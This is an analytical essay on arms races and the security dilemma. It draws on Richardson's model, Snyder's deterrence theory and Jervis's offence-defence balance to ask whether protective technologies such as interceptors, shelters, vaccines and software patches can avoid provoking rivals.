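# Defensive and Deterrent Capabilities, and Whether Protective Technology Avoids Arms Races

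## Arms races, the security dilemma and the argument that protection avoids them

States guard against attack in two broad ways. They limit the harm an attack would do, with fortifications, air defences, shelters and vaccines, and they deter rivals from attacking, above all with nuclear missiles that can strike back. Scholars of international relations have long studied how both affect other states. Much of the present debate took shape in the Cold War, when American and Soviet strategists argued over whether missile defences would make the two countries safer or push them into building more missiles. Similar arguments have returned with artificial intelligence (AI). The central question is whether a state can use protective measures to make itself safer without provoking its rivals into an arms race.

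### What counts as an arms race

In an arms race, rivals build up military capability in response to one another, faster than they otherwise would. A state that buys better tanks, even with a particular neighbour in mind, may only be modernising. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) reports the criteria that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979 to distinguish the two. In an arms race, two or more states increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their military rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities are roughly comparable. According to Wallace, military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year in real terms, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 or 25.

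The years before the First World War fit these thresholds well. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, reproduces the defence budgets that the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson used for the two continental alliances. French and Russian spending together grew by about 4 per cent in 1910 and 7 per cent in 1911, then by 13 per cent in 1912 and 15 per cent in 1913. Germany and Austria-Hungary started later and jumped further: 2 per cent, 2 per cent, 8 per cent, and then 31 per cent in 1913. (The match is rough, since Wallace's thresholds are for real growth and Richardson's table gives plain pounds.)

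American officials talk as if the present competition over AI were an arms race. The US government titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Scharre argues that the label is wrong because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. He also argues that military spending on AI was far too small for an arms race. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

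That figure is too old to settle anything about 2026. Wallace's test also uses the whole defence budget, and two states could race hard in one technology while their total spending barely changed. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) defines an arms race more loosely, as an enduring rivalry between two hostile powers that leads them to acquire military capability competitively. They may compete in warships, warheads or the accuracy of missiles. American and Chinese competition in military AI could well qualify by that definition.

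The law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" for other reasons. They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks. When the American company OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. A leader that moves faster may therefore speed up its followers too. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted decades, but they think AI knowledge leaks more easily. The point about leakage seems to me to deserve more weight than the missing finish line, because arms races have never had one. Smith cites the historian Joseph Maiolo on this difference between arms races and athletic ones. An arms race depends on whether the rivals are arming in response to each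 other. The sceptics concede a good deal on this point. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI competition much better than "arms race" does, and Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create a security dilemma.

### The security dilemma

The term "security dilemma" comes from Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Herz described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack and gathers power to be safe. Its power makes the others less safe, so they prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins. Most later writers use the definition Jervis (1978) gave in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe.

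Two countries can arm against each other even when neither wants the other's territory. Suppose neighbours A and B each have 100 tanks, and A's generals buy 50 more because they worry about a surprise attack. B's generals cannot be sure of A's motives, but they can see that A now has 150 tanks able to cross the border against their own 100, so they buy 50 too. A has then paid for 50 tanks, is no safer than at the start, and has new evidence that B is arming.

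According to Scharre, Glaser (1997) pointed out in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the definition of the security dilemma alone does not explain why a state should mind making its rival less secure. A weaker rival may be easier to deter. The harm comes from the rival's response, which cancels the gain and may leave both states worse off than before.

Jervis contrasted international politics with ordinary life, where people can protect themselves without frightening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. Britain could not do the same with its navy before 1914. It needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet large enough for that could also raid a coast, cut off trade or isolate a colony. German leaders noticed that the fleet could be used this way, regardless of what British leaders intended.

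Jervis thought that some military capabilities may protect a state without threatening others. In his account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether an outsider can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on the offence-defence balance, which is the relative cost of attacking successfully and of defending against that attack. Combining these two variables gave him four situations. The worst is where attack is easier and all weapons look alike, and the best is where defence is easier and the difference is plain. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) rejects this relatively hopeful picture. He argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost always drives them to compete. If he is right, protective technology might change what great powers compete in, but it would seldom stop them from competing.

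### Richardson's equations

Tanks for tanks is one possible outcome. B might also have answered A's 50 tanks with 20, or with 80, and a great deal hangs on which. Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, began during that war to write the process down as mathematics. His model has two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the arms levels of the two countries, for instance their yearly military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.
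- k is the strength of the first country's reaction to the second country's arms, and l the strength of the second's reaction to the first's.
- a and b stand for what Richardson called fatigue and expense: the more a country already spends, the more the burden holds it back.
- g and h are standing grievances, which would push each country to arm even if neither had any weapons. Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, note that negative values represent good will.

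The constants k, l, a and b are all positive. If the second country's arms stay fixed, the first country builds until ax equals ky + g. One extra unit of arms in the second country therefore eventually leads the first to add k/a units. The second country responds to each of those with l/b units of its own, so a full round of action and reaction multiplies the original unit by kl/ab.

If ab exceeds kl, that multiplier is below one, each round is smaller than the last, and the build-up settles at

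x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

If kl exceeds ab, each round is larger than the last and nothing in the model stops it. Suppose that both countries start with no arms and that g = h = 10. In one case reactions are weak and fatigue is strong (k = l = 1, a = b = 2, so ab = 4 and kl = 1). In the other the values change places (k = l = 2, a = b = 1, so ab = 1 and kl = 4). Each country's arms then develop like this:

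| Years | Arms of each country when ab exceeds kl | Arms of each country when kl exceeds ab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 190.9 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

The first pair levels off at 10. The grievances are identical in both columns, so hostility does not explain the difference. Even countries that bear each other good will can end up in a runaway race. With k = l = 2, a = b = 1 and g = h = −10, two countries that each start above 10 arm without limit, while two that each start below 10 disarm. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reports that Richardson suspected much of what people blame as aggressive intent is really defensiveness, and that they mistake a high k or l for a high g or h.

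Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and the model has a mixed record as a description of real arms races. He plotted the yearly increase in the two alliances' combined spending against its level, and his points for 1909 to 1913 fell close to a straight line. The slope put the reaction constants above the fatigue constants, which in the model produces a runaway race. But there were only four points, and he had assumed for simplicity that both alliances had the same constants. Smith adds that the same exponential growth could come from arms industries inside each country, with no reaction between the countries, or from both countries reacting to a third. He reports that most surveys of later work find limited evidence that equations of this type stay stable over time. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 to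 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

These models are therefore unsuitable for forecasting budgets, but they are still useful for seeing what a protective technology would have to change, which is how much a rival adds in response to each increase. Jervis reaches much the same conclusion without mathematics. Where defence has the advantage, a rival can restore its security by adding less than the other side added. The other side can then respond with a still smaller addition, so the two can probably avoid a race.

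### First strike, second strike and mutual vulnerability

Nuclear weapons changed what it means for a state to be secure. A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing such an attack, and submarines that hide at sea are the classic means. Both sides can have this capability at once, in which case each can destroy the other whichever strikes first, a condition called mutual vulnerability. Jervis treats it as the equivalent of an advantage for defence, even though neither side can defend its cities. Deterrence was also fairly cheap when he wrote, as the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. A state can also offset its rival's efforts to gain a first-strike capability by spending much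 less on protecting its own retaliatory forces. But each population's safety depends on the other side's restraint, so any scheme to protect one population worries the other side.

### The argument in four premises

The case for protective technology as a way round arms races is seldom set out in full. It needs four premises.

1. Rivals can see that the capability is only protective.
2. It does not make attack safer for its owner.
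3. It does not raise what rivals must build to stay secure.
4. Having it first, or having more of it, gives no advantage that rivals must match.

Therefore acquiring the capability gives rivals no reason to race.

Each premise rules out one way that A's purchase could alarm B. If B cannot tell a shield from a weapon, it is prudent for B to plan for a weapon. If B can tell, it may still worry that A could attack from behind the shield and survive the retaliation. Even if B is sure that A will never attack, B may still rely for its safety on being able to retaliate, and have to build more missiles to keep that ability. Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, predicted in 1967 that Moscow would respond this way if the United States built a heavy missile defence.

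The premise about being first, or having more, includes gains that a state can make without attacking. A state that has much less to lose than its neighbours can bargain harder with them in a crisis. Jervis makes the related point that states that become invulnerable by becoming stronger than most others can exploit the rest from a position of safety, which makes the weaker states apprehensive and leads them to arm.

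If one premise is false, the inference fails, but an arms race does not necessarily follow. In Richardson's terms, the rival then reacts to some extent, contrary to the argument, but the build-up grows without limit only if the two sides' reactions together outweigh their fatigue.

The argument is appealing because a state can act on it alone, without a treaty, inspectors or trust. It also offers a way to deal with uncertainty about a neighbour's intentions. A government that treats a frightened neighbour as an aggressor feeds the spiral, while one that makes the opposite mistake may repeat Britain's error over Hitler, which Jervis says "helped destroy Europe". A capability that met all four premises would suit both cases, because it would blunt an aggressor's attack without giving a frightened neighbour anything new to fear. If the neighbour copied it, both states would be safer, rather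 than merely poorer as in the story of the tanks.

Some history also supports this argument. Jervis holds that between the world wars the expected strength of defence let the powers content with the existing order pursue compatible policies and avoid arms races. Germany was not content with that order, and its leaders put money and attention into finding a way out of the stalemate that strong defences were expected to produce. They were arming for conquest, so a less threatening posture by France or Britain would not have removed their reason to arm.

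## What separates a protective capability from a deterrent one

Strong defences between the world wars would have limited what an invader could seize, and the expectation that they would hold discouraged some governments from planning an invasion. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished these two effects in a short 1959 monograph, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) put both into one framework to help governments balance deterring an attack against defending themselves if it came.

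### Snyder's distinctions

In Snyder's account, deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability "to damage or deprive us". An army has deterrent value to the extent that it makes an enemy move less likely, and defensive value to the extent that it reduces the damage once the enemy has moved. Yamashita quotes these lines in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* and describes deterrence as psychological and defence as mainly physical. To deter an enemy, a state therefore needs forces and the will to use them, and it must also communicate both to the enemy and be believed.

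Before nuclear weapons, governments seldom had to choose between deterrence and defence. Snyder (1962), in *Deterrence, Defense, and Disengagement*, observed that a country able to defend itself efficiently could more or less deter attack as well. A Kirkus Reviews notice of his book traces the change to the long-range bomber and, later, nuclear weapons. According to Snyder's 1962 article, the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart thought it would be "lunacy" for the United States to start a thermonuclear war over a Soviet attack in Europe, since both countries would be destroying themselves. Yet he also thought that Soviet leaders probably feared that response enough to avoid all but limited attacks, so a weapon could deter well even if it was worthless for defence.

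Snyder also divided deterrence into two types. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening retaliation. He associated denial with troops who could stop an enemy from taking territory, and punishment with nuclear weapons that could devastate the enemy's homeland. The terms are now used more broadly. Defense Priorities (2025), an American foreign-policy think tank, counts economic sanctions and retaliatory air strikes as punishment, and equates denial with the ability to defend successfully.

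Yamashita compares denial and punishment with a formula from the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the cost of the attack to the attacker, R is the further damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B is the benefit it hopes to gain. For denial, p is best read as the chance that the defender's forces stand and fight. The condition is the same as p > B/(B + C + R), which shows how credible each kind of deterrent has to be. Suppose that B is 100 and C is 10. If the defender threatens nuclear punishment and R is 1,000, the attacker holds back if it sees more than a 9 per cent chance of retaliation. If the defender has only conventional forces and R is 40, the chance must exceed 67 per cent.

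Punishment can therefore deter even when the threat is unlikely to be carried out. Such threats are often hard to believe, because a government that carried one out against another nuclear power would expect the same in return. Denial threatens less damage, but the attacker has little reason to doubt that an invaded country will fight, and it can estimate its own losses from public information.

A weakness of George's formula is that it assumes an attacker who meets retaliation gains nothing, which fits denial much better than punishment. A state that has seized a province may lose a city to retaliation and still hold the province. Snyder recognised that a threat of punishment is unlikely to make an invader leave territory it has already occupied, so he argued that a defender needs enough forces on the spot to prevent a quick seizure. Those forces also make the nuclear threat behind them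 more believable. American troops stationed on the border had a similar effect, because a Soviet attack that killed them would have made an American nuclear response more likely.

Beyond a certain point, stronger conventional defences weaken the threat to use nuclear weapons. If NATO had built conventional forces large enough to stop a Soviet invasion without nuclear weapons, Moscow might have concluded that Washington was looking for a way to avoid using them. In the example Yamashita takes from Snyder, the threat begins to weaken at about 40 divisions. A long conventional war would also have weakened it, by giving American leaders time to back down. In the 1960s West European governments resisted American requests for larger conventional forces, partly because they could not afford them and partly because they did not want to weaken the nuclear threat.

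Snyder conceded that no "absolutely sharp distinction" between denial and punishment is possible. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American defence think tank, goes further, arguing that the US government has obscured how deterrence works as a whole, and harmed planning, by writing separate documents on general defence, nuclear forces and missile defence. This is a fair complaint about planning but a weaker objection to the concepts, since explaining how 41 divisions might deter less than 40 requires first separating what the divisions do from what the nuclear threat does.

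### A working test

Snyder's distinction between deterrence and defence suggests a simple test. A capability is protective if it would still reduce the harm from an attacker who didn't know about it. A reinforced cellar saves the same number of people whether or not the bomber's crew has heard of it. A secret ability to bomb the enemy's cities saves nobody, because an enemy who doesn't know about it can't be deterred by it.

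Deterrence and protection also succeed at different times. A deterrent succeeds as long as no attack comes and fails once one does, although missiles that survive the attack can still deter further ones if they persuade the enemy to spare cities it has not yet hit. A protective capability can achieve little until an attack arrives. It is also easier to evaluate, because engineers can fire test missiles at an interceptor battery and count how many it stops. By contrast, years without an attack may mean that the deterrent worked or that nobody wanted to attack.

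Most real defences both protect and deter. An air-defence battery shoots down aircraft, and an enemy who can see it may decide not to send any, which is deterrence by denial. The test works despite this overlap, because it identifies what a capability would still do without its deterrent effect.

Sometimes a government has to give up some protection to get more deterrence, or the reverse. Secrecy is the clearest example, because showing off a defence discourages some attackers but teaches the rest what they have to get round, while hiding it keeps the advantage of surprise but deters nobody. Limited budgets can force a similar choice. In 1959 an American magazine reprinted *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a Foreign Affairs article from the same year about whether American nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack. The magazine's editor, John Loosbrock, added that under the budget rules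 of the time the country could obtain conventional forces only at the expense of its strategic deterrent, and he thought the risk unacceptable.

### Nuclear cases

The test is easy to apply to a cellar, but for nuclear forces it also helps to ask whom or what the capability protects and what it threatens.

Some interceptors protect a weapon, such as a land-based nuclear missile in its underground silo. If the enemy attacks without knowing about the interceptor, more of the owner's missiles survive, so in a narrow sense it passes the test. But a surviving missile can do little for the owner's citizens except deter the next attack. They benefit most if the enemy knows beforehand that the missiles would survive, and so doesn't attack. The interceptor makes it harder for the enemy to disarm the owner with a first strike, but doesn't reduce the enemy's ability to destroy the owner's cities.

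The same interceptor placed at the edge of a city protects people, and would protect them just as well if the enemy had never heard of it, so it passes the test more clearly than it did beside the silo. But it now threatens the enemy's ability to destroy that city in retaliation. The enemy relies on that ability, and each warhead the interceptor can stop weakens it. The National Academy of Sciences' *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* (1997) describes the goal of such a defence as denying the other side its deterrent, and considers the task extraordinarily difficult. One half-megaton weapon could kill half a million people. If each life is valued at $1 million, that loss comes to about $500 billion, while the weapon and its delivery system cost between $10 million and $100 million.

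A defence can therefore be excellent for silos but inadequate for cities. If an enemy fires one warhead at each of 100 silos, and interceptors stop half of them while the rest destroy their targets, 50 missiles survive, which is ample for retaliation. If the enemy fires the same 100 warheads at cities and interceptors again stop half, the other 50 kill about 25 million people at the Academy's rate.

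A fallout shelter also protects people, in its case from radioactive dust, though it is little help against a nearby blast. It works even if the enemy does not know about it. Although shelters cannot hit anything or stop a warhead, they weaken the enemy's retaliation, as interceptors over a city do, because the same warheads kill fewer people. A few thousand private shelters would hardly matter to a military planner, but it might matter if there were shelters for a whole population, with stored food and regular drills.

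A missile submarine, by contrast, fails the test because it stops no warheads and saves no one if the enemy attacks without knowing about it. It works only by threatening what the enemy values, so the enemy has to know that the submarine exists and believe that its crew would fire. Its location, however, must stay secret. The submarine does not weaken the enemy's ability to retaliate, provided that its missiles are not accurate enough to destroy the enemy's forces in a surprise attack.

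A strike on the enemy's missiles before launch is the most awkward case. A missile destroyed on the ground cannot hit the owner's cities, and the strike works best if the enemy never suspected it was coming, since an enemy who did would hide the missiles or fire them sooner. Read literally, the test makes this capability protective. Many strategists have reasoned this way. Yamashita quotes the Japanese scholar Shinichi Ogawa, who regards counterforce, the ability to attack a rival's weapons and command systems, as the most effective means of limiting damage. But counterforce threatens the enemy's second-strike capability more directly than anything else in this group. And if the enemy had not decided to attack, the strike starts the war whose damage it was meant to limit.

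A capability can pass the test and still be very dangerous to a rival, because the test shows only how the capability helps its owner.

### Why protecting weapons can be safer than protecting people

In nuclear strategy, protecting people is often more threatening to a rival than protecting weapons. Mutual vulnerability depends on both sides being able to retaliate. Measures that help weapons survive, such as silo interceptors or submarines, make retaliation more certain and give both sides less reason to strike early. City interceptors and large-scale shelters help people survive, which reduces the harm a rival could do in retaliation and so weakens its ability to deter an attack.

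This reversal depends on accepting that mutual vulnerability should be preserved, and American strategists disagreed about that. In Yamashita's account, the "deterrence school" thought nuclear weapons were unlike all others and put mutual deterrence first. The "defense school" treated them more like ordinary weapons and worried about how to defend the country if deterrence failed. That worry was reasonable, because deterrence does not prevent an accidental launch or stop a leader who does not care about retaliation. In those cases, a country that has left its cities undefended for the sake of stability suffers the full damage of the attack.

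Once Soviet weapons could reach the United States, its European allies doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Hamburg. Ogawa argued that the American promise to use nuclear weapons for its allies would be believable only if the United States could limit damage to itself. A defence of American cities could therefore strengthen the American deterrent while weakening the Soviet one. An ally and the Soviet Union could agree about what the defence did, yet the ally could feel safer because of it and the Soviet Union less safe. Yamashita reports that the deterrence school's approach might steady relations with Moscow but reduce the allies' confidence, while the defence school's might reassure the allies but raise the risk of a surprise nuclear attack.

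### Vaccines and software

Unlike protection against nuclear weapons, protecting people from other weapons usually threatens no one. A secret vaccine stockpile is almost a pure case of protection. It saves the same number of people whether or not the attacker knew about it, and it deters nobody while it stays secret. If the government announced the stockpile, it would gain some deterrence by denial, since a disease that cannot spread makes a poor weapon, but it would also tell a determined attacker which diseases to avoid. The doses threaten no one unless the government that owns them is considering releasing the disease itself.

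A software patch closes a flaw in a program and protects everyone who installs it. Attackers who do not know about the patch may waste effort trying to exploit the flaw. Publishing the patch also creates a risk, because a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw and use it against people who have not yet updated. A patch does not endanger anyone in the usual sense, but it takes a tool away from any foreign intelligence service that was keeping the flaw in reserve, for spying or for answering a cyberattack in kind. If that service's government relied heavily on the tool to deter attacks, the patch would weaken its deterrent, as a missile interceptor defending a city does, though to a much smaller degree.

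### Two attempts to classify defensive technology

Snyder was writing about armed forces. More recent writers have tried to define what makes any kind of technology defensive. One is Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum. His late 2023 essay proposed speeding up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, an approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, sorts defensive technologies into four domains by what they work on. Physical defence works on large objects, biological defence works on microscopic ones, and cyber defence and information defence both belong to the digital world. He gives air filtering as an example of biological defence and Community Notes, a system that lets social-media users add corrections to misleading posts, as an example of information defence. Tools in all four domains should be better at building and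 protecting than at destroying.

Buterin adds a political condition, that the technology should not depend on handing more power to a central authority. He wants the sort of defence he associates with democratic Switzerland, and contrasts it with the castles of medieval lords. A stone wall is hard to use for attack, but a lord who is safe behind one can do as he likes to the villages outside. In 2025 Buterin also placed technologies on a scale from "survive" to "thrive", to show that many tools serve both purposes. Solar panels and batteries support economic growth and also keep the lights on when a central grid fails.

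One blog post, written to be more systematic than Buterin, defines defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo and divides them into three kinds. Securing technologies make sure that a course of action people have already chosen happens. Assuring technologies help people work out what will happen where they have no direct control. Insuring technologies help people return to normal after something has gone wrong. This definition is broad enough to cover fire sprinklers, which protect against accidents as well as arson.

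The seven cases show where the two schemes differ.

| Capability | Effect on a rival's ability to retaliate | Is it better at protecting than destroying? (Buterin) | Does it preserve the status quo? (blog post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor at a silo | None | Yes | Yes, by securing retaliation |
| Interceptor at a city | Weakens it | Yes | Yes for the city, no for mutual vulnerability |
| Fallout shelter | Weakens it if shelters are numerous | Yes | Yes, by insuring, with the same doubt if shelters are numerous |
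| Secret vaccine stockpile | Usually none | Yes, though secrecy conflicts with his wish for openness | Yes, by insuring |
| Missile submarine | None, if it cannot destroy the rival's forces | No | Yes, by securing retaliation |
| Software patch | Usually none | Yes | Yes, by securing |
| Strike before launch | Destroys some or all of it | No | No, if the status quo is peace |

Buterin's criterion works well for shelters, vaccines and patches. It also gives the common-sense answer on the strike before launch, which the unknown-attacker test gets wrong. But it cannot separate the two interceptors, because they are the same machine and differ only in what stands behind them. His political condition does not separate them either, since a national government would run both. The criterion also puts the submarine in the same class as the pre-launch strike, although the submarine supports mutual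 vulnerability and the strike would end it. These failings are not serious for his purpose, because he wants a world in which defence is easier for everyone, while the nuclear cases depend on how one country's defence affects a particular rival.

The status-quo definition handles the submarine better. A submarine ensures that retaliation its government has already decided on would take place, which exactly fits the description of a securing technology. But the definition requires someone to specify which status quo counts. An interceptor over a city, for example, preserves the city but disturbs the nuclear balance. The blog post acknowledges a political version of this difficulty, with the example of a dictator whose subjects cannot tamper with the AI models that watch them. It also warns that better bunkers may make people more willing to start wars, and might even provoke their enemies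 to attack.

A comment on the post proposed instead that a technology is offensive if it gives someone a reason to strike pre-emptively, and defensive if it makes retaliation possible. By this test, the silo interceptor and the submarine are defensive and the pre-launch strike is offensive, which matches the logic of mutual vulnerability. The city interceptor is also offensive if its owner could hope to attack first and block the retaliation. The test is of little use for most vaccines and patches, because the people they protect were not relying on retaliation.

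## Whether a rival can tell that a capability is only protective

The argument that protective technology avoids arms races depends on rivals correctly judging why a government bought a weapon. They have to infer this from satellite photographs, published budgets, military exercises and spies' reports. Jervis's two variables, the offence-defence balance and whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, are the usual starting point for estimating how often rivals can judge correctly.

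### Jervis's four situations

Jervis divided the offence-defence balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The answer mainly affects arms races. The second is whether, given the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike or to wait. That mainly affects whether a crisis turns into a war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a country has spent $10 billion guarding a border and its neighbour would need $30 billion worth of forces to break through, the ratio is 3.

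Van Evera (1998) points out in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that conquest is almost never easier than defence in absolute terms, so "offence has the advantage" usually means only that attacking is easier than normal. That is still enough to change how states behave. Suppose a country has twice its neighbour's forces, and later the neighbour has twice the country's. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, neither could conquer the other at either point, but if it needs only one and a half times, each could conquer the other while it was ahead.

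Distinguishability is about whether the weapons and policies that protect a state would also let it attack. Jervis argued that a strong defence only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between defensive and offensive forces "comes close to abolishing it".

| Situation | Pressure to race | What a state that wants only security can do | What its weapons reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack is easier, and weapons look alike | Very strong | Little, except arm as an aggressor would and perhaps strike first | Almost nothing |
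| Defence is easier, but weapons look alike | Moderate | Answer increases slowly and keep smaller forces than its rival | The types reveal little, but a low total is reassuring |
| Attack is easier, but weapons differ | Weak if defences are affordable, stronger if they are not | Buy defences and watch for rivals who buy something else | A good deal, unless defence costs so much that peaceful states also buy offensive weapons |
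| Defence is easier, and weapons differ | Weak | Rely on defensive weapons | The most |

Jervis thinks the second situation fits most of history. Fortifications were strong, but the armies and mobile guns beside them could support an attack. For the third, he imagines two nuclear powers that keep their missiles on submarines and then both get very good at finding submarines. A peaceful government could refrain from building submarine hunters, but it would be tempted to build them because it knows it would never exploit the advantage and expects its rival to know this too.

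Jervis places Europe before 1914 in both the worst situation and the best. Leaders at the time thought attack was much easier than defence and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces, so they behaved as the first row of the table predicts. But their actual technology, trenches and machine guns, greatly favoured defence. If leaders had understood this, according to Jervis, France and Germany could each have made themselves secure behind strong defences.

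Jervis assumes that easier attack is worse for everyone. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* questions this with a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. It agrees that a strong defensive advantage is best, since states can then deter attack while spending little on arms. But as attack gets easier, the states' welfare falls and then partly recovers, so it is lowest somewhere in the middle. If the model is right, a technology that helps defence only a little could make both states worse off when attack is very easy.

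### What a purchase reveals about motives

Jervis expected three benefits where offensive and defensive forces differ. Peaceful states could recognise one another. They would have warning of aggression, because an aggressor would first have to build offensive weapons. They could also agree to ban those weapons.

In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser examines what a rival learns from seeing a weapons purchase. He separates two reasons for wanting to expand, insecurity and greed, and allows that a state may have both. Jervis had observed that governments tend to assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival's weapons are for. Glaser objects that this is bad logic, because if a greedy state and an insecure one would buy the same weapon, the purchase is no evidence either way.

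Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is greedy. If A buys tanks that any state in its position would buy, B's estimate should stay at 30 per cent. If A instead buys a weapon that 90 per cent of greedy states would want but only 30 per cent of peaceful ones, the estimate should rise to 56 per cent. If A visibly forgoes that weapon, the estimate should fall to about 6 per cent. When weapons are distinguishable, A's choices can therefore either reassure B or alarm it.

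The 30 per cent of peaceful states that buy an offensive weapon may do so for any of four reasons that Glaser gives. Defence may be far more expensive than offence, the state may have promised to fight for an ally, it may need to retake land lost early in a war, or it may want to deter attack by threatening a counter-attack. The United States has had all four reasons at one time or another. So even a rival that classifies every weapon correctly can misjudge whether the government that owns them is peaceful.

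Glaser's correction does not by itself explain why mistrust grows between states whose weapons are ambiguous. He draws part of the explanation from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. If B believes that A might already feel safe, A's new arms look unnecessary, and B wonders what they are for. Democracies may be especially prone to start this spiral. A democratic government may believe that everyone knows it is peaceful, and so arm without restraint. When its rival responds, the government concludes that the rival is greedy, because it assumes the rival knew there was nothing to fear. A government that calls its new programme "purely defensive" and expects others to believe it could make the same mistake.

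Mistaking a frightened state for a greedy one is dangerous because the two call for different responses. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) explains that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by building up military advantages and showing resolve. Doing this to a frightened state worsens the spiral.

A state can try to prove its motives by giving up weapons, but this may leave it exposed if the rival is greedy. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has much of an advantage. This poses a problem for the idea that stronger defences bring reassurance. One likely explanation is that offensive weapons pose little threat where defence is very strong, so giving them up proves little.

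### Can weapons be sorted at all?

*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) lists the standard criticisms of the theory, starting with the claims that nobody can classify weapons as offensive or defensive and that states misjudge the offense-defense balance. Lynn-Jones finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but these two bear directly on whether a rival can recognise that a capability is only protective.

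Tanks are the usual example of a weapon that can serve both attack and defense, and much depends on how an army plans to use them. German tanks led the attack through the Ardennes in 1940, and a concentrated French reserve of tanks would have been the best way to cut it off.

Whether a fortification threatens a rival can depend on where it is. Under the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and in return the United States promised not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Strong bases in the Philippines would have let an American fleet operate near Japan, so leaving them weak made an American attack harder. The United States refused to discuss limits on its defences in Hawaii, arguing that they posed no threat to Japan.

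The complaint about misjudgement is harder to answer. Van Evera, who defends the theory, thinks that leaders imagine an offensive advantage more often than they face one, and that the false belief is as dangerous as a real advantage. He also argues that governments become more secretive when they think conquest is easy, because they could lose the country if a plan leaked. If so, Jervis's two variables are linked, because fear of attack leads states to hide the facts a rival would need to recognise a defensive force. Inspection then becomes both more necessary and harder to arrange.

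Critics also dispute whether the offense-defense balance means anything definite. Van Evera's version includes doctrine, domestic politics and diplomacy as well as weapons and terrain, and several critics replied that nobody could measure such a mixture. Lynn-Jones suggests giving up the search for a single balance and accepting that different ones may hold globally, within a region or between two particular states. The balance between two states is the most useful for judging a protective technology, because a rival wants to know how the technology affects its own position. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) agrees that the balance affects whether competition turns violent, but doubts that an advantage for clearly defensive weapons offers a reliable way out of the security dilemma.

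### Geneva, 1932

The League of Nations opened a disarmament conference in Geneva in February 1932, attended by about sixty states. In April the delegates accepted the principle of "qualitative" disarmament, which meant banning or limiting the types of weapon most useful for attack, and asked committees of military experts to identify those weapons.

Many delegations classed as offensive the weapons that other countries relied on. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Britain, which German submarines had come close to starving in 1917, wanted to abolish submarines and keep battleships. States with small navies tended to want the opposite. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to own tanks, military aircraft or heavy artillery, and Germany called all of them offensive. It also called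 France's frontier forts offensive, because troops could gather behind them before an attack.

Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that even without a fine line, practical people could see that some weapons fell well to one side of it. The experts partly supported him. Most agreed that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were especially valuable to an attacker, though they disagreed about what counted as "heavy". One committee declared that weapons unable to move under their own power, or able to do so only after a long delay, were useful only for defending a state's own territory.

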